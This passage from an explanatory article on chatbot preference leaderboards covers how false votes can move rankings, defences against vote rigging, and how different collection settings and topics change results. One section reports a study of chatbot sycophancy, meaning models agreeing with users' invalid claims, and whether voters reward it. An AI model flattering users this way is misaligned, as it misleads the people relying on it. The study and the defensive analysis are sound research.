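Leaderboards with more votes are harder to manipulate, but only in proportion to the number of votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that false votes amounting to less than 2% of the total could often move a model two or three places. Two percent is 2,000 votes on a leaderboard with 100,000, and about 185,000 on Arena's text ranking. Someone who could concentrate false votes on a single model might need fewer. Models just below a cluster of similar scores were the easiest to move, because a small gain carries them past several others.

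### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can depend on a few votes even if nobody is cheating. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another.

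In the two votes, the second-placed version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The more surprising a result is, the more it changes a model's score. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss moves its score nine times as far as a win does, so two unexpected losses can decide which of two nearly tied models ranks higher.

MT-Bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, was much more stable. Changing which model ranked first required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that better judges and questions explain this. But they also found that the gap between scores strongly affects stability, and MT-Bench had only six models, so larger gaps may explain part of the difference.

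These tests remove the votes whose loss would most affect the ranking, whereas losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. They mainly show that the order of two nearly equal models means little. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the lower-ranked model to overtake the higher one by more than their margins of error, it took 13 times as many changes on average. Showing close models as tied, as Arena's rank spreads do, therefore gives readers some protection against small manipulations as well as ordinary noise.

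### Making false votes expensive

No site can stop an organiser from hiring enough people to vote dishonestly, but it can raise the price. The study with Arena's developers gives the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

*N* is the number of actions needed and *m* is the maximum that one account may perform. The three costs are for an account, a single action and the software that recognises models. The brackets around *N*/*m* mean rounding up. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attack costs little more than the software, which the researchers built for about $440.

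If each account is limited to 50 battles, the attack of 45,000 battles needs 900 accounts. Requiring a login through an email provider or phone number makes each account harder for the attacker to obtain, while most ordinary visitors already have an email address or phone number.

A strict limit would also affect honest visitors. The study suggests basing it on normal behaviour, for example the median number of queries, but that would restrict half of the site's users, including the regulars who cast many of its votes. A site could instead let people keep using it but count only their first few dozen votes. Requiring logins could also affect honest visitors, who may ask different questions or stop visiting when they are no longer anonymous.

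The site can also require a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop automated programs, for each action. Solving one takes a visitor a few seconds, but an attacker has to pay a solving service each time. The site could also give repeated prompts little or no weight. An attacker would then have to train new recognition software for each prompt, at about $2.20 a time, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles. Discounting repeated prompts would not stop developers who can recognise their own model's answers to any prompt, and it would reduce the weight of votes from honest people who ask common questions.

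Fleisig and colleagues also recommend preventing people from viewing many battles without voting, since an organiser may skip every battle that doesn't include the favoured model. But most of Arena's battles seem to end without a vote, so a rule strict enough to catch organisers might also penalise people who only wanted an answer.

### Testing for unusual voters

Statistical tests look for people whose votes differ too much from everyone else's. LMSYS tried one in 2024. For each vote, the method looks at earlier votes on the same two models and calculates how unusual the new one is:

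$$p_i = \frac{1 + \text{earlier votes at least as extreme}}{1 + \text{all earlier votes on the pair}}$$

A small *p<sub>i</sub>* means that few people voted that way. One unusual vote proves nothing, so the method combines a person's first *j* votes:

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

The system flags a person if *M<sub>j</sub>* is higher than honest voting would usually produce. For example, if every vote has a *p<sub>i</sub>* of 0.2, the total passes after 15 votes the stricter of the two thresholds LMSYS tried. The system checks at five random points in a person's first 100 votes, so nobody can behave well just for the check.

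LMSYS tested the method on 25 users it had picked out as anomalous, such as people who had typed "hi" 100 times, and 25 normal ones. These are the results with the stricter threshold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

LMSYS described the method for detecting anomalous users as effective, with a true positive rate of about 90%. That figure is the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14). The method caught only 13 of the 25 anomalous users, or 52%. LMSYS found that the users the method missed didn't always behave abnormally.

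The high accuracy among flagged users depends on half of the sample being anomalous. If only one user in 100 were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, the system would flag about 52 anomalous users and 396 normal ones in every 10,000. The error rates are very uncertain because each group had only 25 people, but they are a good reason to review flagged users before deleting their votes. The anomalous users in the test were careless or repetitive rather than trying to avoid detection.

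A later study with Arena's developers simulated a voter who always voted for one model and chose at random in all other battles. A statistical test could identify this voter from their voting pattern. But when the voter followed the public ranking in the other battles, their votes looked normal enough to pass the test.

Combining votes from many accounts would help against organisers who spread their votes thinly. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether someone's votes almost always improve the same model's rank, even in battles between other models. An honest person's votes should have mixed effects. The researchers acknowledge that this check becomes difficult when many people take part or when each person casts only a few false votes.

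### What to publish, and when

Publishing the ranking helps manipulators imitate normal voters. One defence is to add small random errors to the published scores. Anyone who copies the altered ranking will vote slightly differently from real users, and the site can detect the difference. In simulations, larger errors made detection easier but also disturbed the order more. If the errors had a standard deviation of ten points, a true lead of seven points would appear reversed 31% of the time. This is a serious drawback for a leaderboard whose readers care about small gaps.

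Delaying publication does less harm. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest postponing an update, or collecting more votes on the relevant pairs, when a change in rank depends on very few votes. Staff would have time to look for coordinated voting, and its organisers would have to wait to see whether it had worked. New models would also take longer to appear, which may disappoint visitors and developers.

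Releasing individual votes involves a similar trade-off. Singh and colleagues could not have examined Arena's practices without public records, and the released Llama 4 battles let people judge that model's answers. But the same records help someone rigging votes calculate which ones would be most useful. Keeping the records secret would give limited protection, because Min and colleagues also designed a method that needs only the published scores. Releasing votes after several months seems a reasonable compromise, since outsiders could still check old rankings but would learn less about the current one.

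### Changing how votes count

A site can also calculate its rankings in a way that is less sensitive to organised voting. Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives more weight to wins by models with strong results. With this version, the most a model could gain from the entry of copies of other models fell from 15 places to eight. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change limits extreme cases but doesn't make most models harder to move up the ranking.

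To limit the effect of chosen prompts, they propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Ten thousand extra questions in Hungarian would then count no more than a hundred would. But if a language that few people use counts as much as English, a small number of organised votes in it could affect the whole ranking. Setting the weights in proportion to the target population's needs would reduce this risk.

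A site can use the methods of Huang and colleagues to find the votes that a rank depends on and have people read them. In their example, an AI judge classed both decisive votes as atypical of users' preferences. Deleting votes for that reason alone would penalise honest people with unusual tastes. Unless there is separate evidence of cheating, it would be fairer to show the two models as tied and collect more votes on them.

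## Do different collection settings lead to different conclusions?

Rankings can disagree even without tampering, because each one comes from particular people judging responses to particular prompts, and the main collection settings differ in almost every respect. For example, Copilot Arena's ranking of models only loosely matched Chatbot Arena's.

| Setting | Participants | Reward | Prompts | Answers compared | Chief gap |
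|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors who find the site | Free use of models | Their own | Mostly random pairs, with some models favoured | People with little interest in AI |
| HUMAINE | Prolific members in the US and UK, by quota | £9 an hour | Their own, with at least three messages | Pairs with an uncertain winner | Other countries |
| PRISM | 1,500 Prolific members born in 75 countries | £9 an hour | Their own, partly steered towards values and controversy | Up to four of 21 models | People who don't speak English |
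| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in five countries | $28–90 an hour | Preset, then steered | Four answers from one model | Differences between models |
| Anthropic HH | 143 crowdworkers | Pay | Their own, some meant to provoke harm | Two replies from Anthropic's models | Almost everyone else |
| Copilot Arena | Programmers | Free code suggestions | Code in progress | Fast pairs favoured | Anything except code |
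| Inclusion Arena | Users of two apps | The app itself | Messages in progress | Models with similar scores | Other kinds of app |

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

A chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with users when it should correct them. A common explanation for sycophancy is that people vote for agreement and developers then train models on the votes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in three settings. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's HH and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,787 in which the user made at least one claim.

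An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable and so on. It also judged how open the user seemed to disagreement, and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit agreement (6). If *S*⁺ is the preferred answer's place on that scale and *S*⁻ is the other answer's, the measure of interest is

$$\text{gap} = P(S^+ > S^-) - P(S^+ < S^-)$$

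A positive gap means people tended to choose the more agreeable answer. Three of the researchers labelled 299 test answers for inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched their majority view on 92%. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged an answer that the majority considered acceptable, so the grader probably overstates how often models agree inappropriately.

Users made different kinds of claims in the three datasets. One example can contain several kinds.

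| | Anthropic HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with a claim | 18,064 | 12,759 | 10,964 |
| Factual claims | 92% | 86% | 59% |
| Claims about the user's own actions or work | 48% | 64% | 69% |
| Moral or interpersonal claims | 13% | 18% | 30% |
| Claims about what the user is like | 13% | 10% | 37% |

HH had a larger share of valid claims than Chatbot Arena, which had more invalid ones. Chatbot Arena also had the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement.

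The next table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative. The last column excludes comparisons where the two were equally agreeable.

| | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

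When one answer was more agreeable than the other, unpaid visitors and paid crowdworkers favoured it equally often. The two-point difference between their gaps comes entirely from ties. Community Alignment is the exception, and its participants had fewer chances to favour the more agreeable answer because the two answers were equally agreeable in seven out of ten comparisons.

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely to agree inappropriately, by 2.3 percentage points in HH, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, they were also 4.1 points less likely to wrongly challenge a valid claim. The apparent preference for flattery therefore partly reflects users' reasonable dislike of being contradicted when they are right.

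The different mix of claims doesn't fully explain why Community Alignment differs from the other datasets. Among valid claims from users who seemed open to disagreement, the gap was 13.9 in HH, 13.4 in Chatbot Arena and 3.2 in Community Alignment. Restricting Community Alignment to English left its overall gap at 0.7. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena visitors pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators think more about values. That is plausible, but the answers in Community Alignment also all came from a single, newer model. The researchers did this work at Meta, which produced Community Alignment, and they recommend its approach of recruiting representative annotators and deliberately varying the answers.

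For narrower questions, the choice of dataset can reverse the conclusion. As the stakes for the user went from low to high, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH. A researcher using only Chatbot Arena would conclude that people want more agreement when more is at stake, while one using only HH would conclude the opposite. For invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some of these subgroups may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points, so only the largest differences between them deserve much weight.

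### Different rankings from the same website

Arena's votes also give different rankings for different topics. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 into 53 topics and compared the ranking in each with the overall one. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, but 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for processing and analysing data. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

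MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in maths, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. That win rate is more than eight standard errors from its win rate on other topics. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even though the researchers searched many combinations of model and topic for the most extreme case.

Moondra and colleagues divided the same public dataset by language, task and hour. Rankings for a single hour or task predicted votes about as weakly as the global ranking did, while rankings for a single language appeared to predict them much better. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last of 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa.

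The weak effect of task doesn't contradict Jung and colleagues. Moondra and colleagues used ten broad, overlapping labels, such as "creativity" and "problem solving", which can hide differences between narrower topics. Models can also rank differently from one topic to another even if knowing the topic doesn't make individual votes easier to predict. The result for hours comes from only a few months of data, so it doesn't rule out slower changes, such as voters' rising standards.

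### Can five rankings replace one?

Moondra and colleagues looked for a small set of rankings to replace the global list. They say a ranking *r* "covers" a vote if it gave the winner a high enough chance of winning:

$$P_r(\text{winner beats loser}) \geq 1 - \lambda$$

A lower λ makes the test stricter. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one ranking in the set does. The researchers fitted 389 rankings to different groups of votes, then built a set by repeatedly adding the ranking that covered the most votes not yet covered. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same λ. At one setting, the five were fitted to votes in Thai and to votes on creative prompts in Dutch, maths in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian.

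The 96% figure doesn't show that voters fall into five groups, because a vote on an English prompt counts as covered if the Thai ranking happens to predict it, whatever the voter thinks of the other models. Two rankings in opposite orders, with wide gaps between the models, would cover every vote even if everyone had voted at random.

Small groups make this problem worse. The researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and a ranking with 51 adjustable scores can match most of a tiny group's votes even if those votes are random. Grouping votes by task produces much larger groups than grouping them by language, so group size probably explains some of language's apparent advantage. A fairer test would fit each ranking to half of a group's votes and use it to predict the other half.

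Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of votes with a winner cancel out, meaning that each is offset by an opposite vote on the same two models. Their abstract puts the share at nearly two-thirds. This can happen even when groups of voters don't disagree with each other. If model A beats model B in 64 of 100 battles among every kind of voter, its 36 losses cancel 36 of its wins, so 72% of the votes cancel out.

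The study is good evidence that the global list predicts individual votes poorly. The list gave the winner at least a 70% chance in only about one vote in ten. It is still unknown how much of the remaining disagreement comes from language. Where language matters, the reason may be that speakers of different languages want different things, or that a model writes worse Arabic than English.

### Arena and HUMAINE on the same models

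In autumn 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on both HUMAINE and Arena's text leaderboard, where it had 1,451 points in October, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*. Its first place was nearly certain on HUMAINE, while LMArena listed three Claude models as possible leaders too. Two of those were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after HUMAINE's launch, so the results don't contradict each other.

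The two rankings conflict further down. The next table takes HUMAINE's first top ten from BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users* and its July 2026 ranks from *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026). The Arena ranks come from the global ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted to Arena's 2025 votes and from Arena's own list of 22 November 2026.

| Models | HUMAINE | Arena |
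|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium | 3rd of 27, autumn 2025 | Last of 52, April–July 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4 | 2nd and 4th of 27, autumn 2025 | Below 15th and 3rd of 52, April–July 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | About 27th and 40th of 54, July 2026 | 152nd and 119th of 427, November 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | About 27th and 42nd of 54, July 2026 | 152nd and 113th of 427, November 2026 |

The difference for Magistral is far larger than the uncertainty. On HUMAINE, the uncertainty range for its score overlapped with those of Grok 4 and Grok 3, so its true rank could have been fifth, but not last. Moondra and colleagues give no margins of error, but even if Magistral had only 500 votes, its margin of error would be roughly 70 points at most, and the 15th model was 169 points ahead of it.

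The reversal between GPT-4.1 and o3 also looks real. In the 2025 Arena votes, o3 was fourth and at least 57 points ahead of GPT-4.1. On HUMAINE, GPT-4.1 was level with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. Terra beat Sol, a related model, 61% of the time, and o3 ranked two places below Sol, so GPT-4.1 should beat o3 about 61% of the time there. Bhatia, writing for Prolific, warns that exact ranks are uncertain for new models, but puts Terra's rank in the twenties and Sol's between the mid-thirties and about forty.

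The result for GPT-5 is harder to interpret because the two leaderboards may have tested different versions of it. Arena's entry is "GPT-5 (High)", which uses a high setting for reasoning effort, whereas HUMAINE used models' default settings, according to its paper.

### What could explain the differences?

Programming could explain some of the difference between Arena and HUMAINE. It made up about 30% of Arena's prompts in the votes that Jung and colleagues studied, while technical assistance made up less than 3% of HUMAINE's conversations. But it can't plausibly explain the whole reversal between o3 and GPT-4.1. If o3 wins 39% of battles on HUMAINE, it would have to win about 79% of programming battles and 38% of all others to tie on Arena, and Arena's voters put it well ahead. Other differences between the prompts could still matter.

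Age and question wording alone can't explain Magistral's fall. In the reported results, it never ranked below 10th in any age group or below 12th on any question, and neither rank is close to last. However, HUMAINE's members may differ from Arena's visitors in ways that age doesn't capture, such as how often they write code.

Conversation length could be part of the explanation. Early Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns, while HUMAINE's median was six. Magistral came second on HUMAINE's question about how smoothly the model adapted, which is hard to judge from one answer. Bhatia found something similar for the GPT-5.6 models, which often lost because people found their answers too short or cold. But those people also had different questions and reasons for taking part, so this doesn't establish that length was the cause.

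### Why adjusting the data isn't enough

Arena and HUMAINE differ in recruitment, pay, prompts, conversation length, questions and pairing, and many combinations of these differences could produce the same two rankings. An analyst can reweight Arena's prompts to match HUMAINE's topics, but reweighting can't show how Arena's voters would vote if they were paid, because Arena has no paid votes.

Adjusting can also remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. If free access attracts people who write more coding prompts, holding topics constant would hide that effect.

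### An experiment that separates the causes

A factorial experiment varies several conditions independently, so that every combination occurs. To study recruitment and pay, a researcher could draw people at random from a list of addresses and send two kinds of invitation. Both would offer free use of leading models, and one would also offer a fee. The researcher would then make a surprise payment to a random half of the people who accepted the unpaid invitation.

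| Group | Invitation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Free use only | None |
| B | Free use only | Surprise fee |
| C | Free use and a fee | Promised fee |

Groups A and B accepted the same offer, so a difference in their votes would show how pay changes behaviour. Groups B and C both receive the fee, so a difference between their votes would mainly show how the offer changes who takes part. People might react differently to a surprise fee than to a promised one, so the researcher should announce the surprise fee well before voting starts.

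People within each group would also be randomly assigned either to write their own prompts or to judge responses to prompts drawn from all three groups. Everyone judging responses to other people's prompts would see the same mixture of prompts, so differences between groups in that condition would come from how people judge rather than from what they ask. The models and their settings, the pairing rule, the number of messages and the wording of the question would stay the same.

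The researcher could analyse the votes by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(a \text{ wins})}{P(b \text{ wins})} = (\xi_a - \xi_b) + F(\phi_a - \phi_b) + R(\rho_a - \rho_b) + W(\omega_a - \omega_b)$$

*F* is 1 if the voter receives a fee, *R* is 1 if the invitation promised one, and *W* is 1 if someone else wrote the prompt. Otherwise each is 0. The numbers φ, ρ and ω measure how much each condition raises or lowers a model's score. Extra terms could test combinations, such as whether pay matters more when voters judge responses to other people's prompts.

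An 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in one pair's win rate would require about 1,570 votes in each group, or 4,700 in all. At HUMAINE's cost of a little over £2 per comparison, the fees would be about £7,000. Testing whether the effect of pay differs by five points between the two kinds of prompt would require about four times as many votes.

Even this experiment wouldn't reproduce Arena's audience, because people who accept an invitation differ from people who find the site themselves. Adding a group of real Arena visitors, with the same prompts and models, would show how much this difference affects the results.

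Earlier studies have varied some of these conditions one at a time. PRISM and Community Alignment each varied the instructions for prompts while keeping the same participants, but only PRISM can show how this affects a ranking of models. Experiments by Mason and Watts and by Ho, Slivkins and colleagues varied pay, but for tasks other than preference votes.

HUMAINE could test conversation length more cheaply by asking people to vote after the first pair of answers and again at the end. The people, prompts and models would be the same both times, so a change in the ranking would show what the extra messages added. Some people might stick to their first choice to be consistent, so a randomly chosen half should vote only at the end.
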